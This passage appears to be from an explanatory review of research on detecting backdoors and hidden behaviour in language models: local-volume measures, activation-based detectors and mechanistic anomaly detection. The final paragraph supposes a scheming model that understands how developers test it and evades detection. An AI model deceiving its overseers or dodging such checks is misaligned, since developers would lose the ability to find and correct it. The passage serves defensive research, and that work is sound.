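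Comparing different inputs within the same network would avoid the need for a clean twin. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the volume on a narrow set of inputs, such as mathematics problems, which might show how hard the network is "thinking" about them. An unusually small volume on questions that seem easy could then be a reason to investigate. They call the idea speculative and haven't tested it.

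Recent work on detecting hidden behaviour mostly looks at what happens inside a network on particular inputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detector on eight language models with backdoors or similar hidden behaviour. The detector uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. In every model, inputs that triggered the behaviour stood out from harmless ones, scoring about 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal. They also scored higher than inputs that closely resembled the triggers. When the researchers varied the length of backdoor training, the detector picked up the backdoor before it worked.

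These results help an investigator more than a single volume would, because they point to the inputs that cause the unusual behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also looks for outputs produced by unusual internal processes, and discusses singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient as background. No published backdoor detector appears to use local volume itself.

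It is less clear how well any of these methods would work on a scheming model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) doesn't assume that a special word or pattern triggers the unusual behaviour, so it is more relevant to scheming than ordinary backdoor detection is. But the models in that study used faulty rules of thumb and weren't trying to deceive anyone. A detector that works on them might fail on a model that understands how developers test it and tries to avoid being caught.
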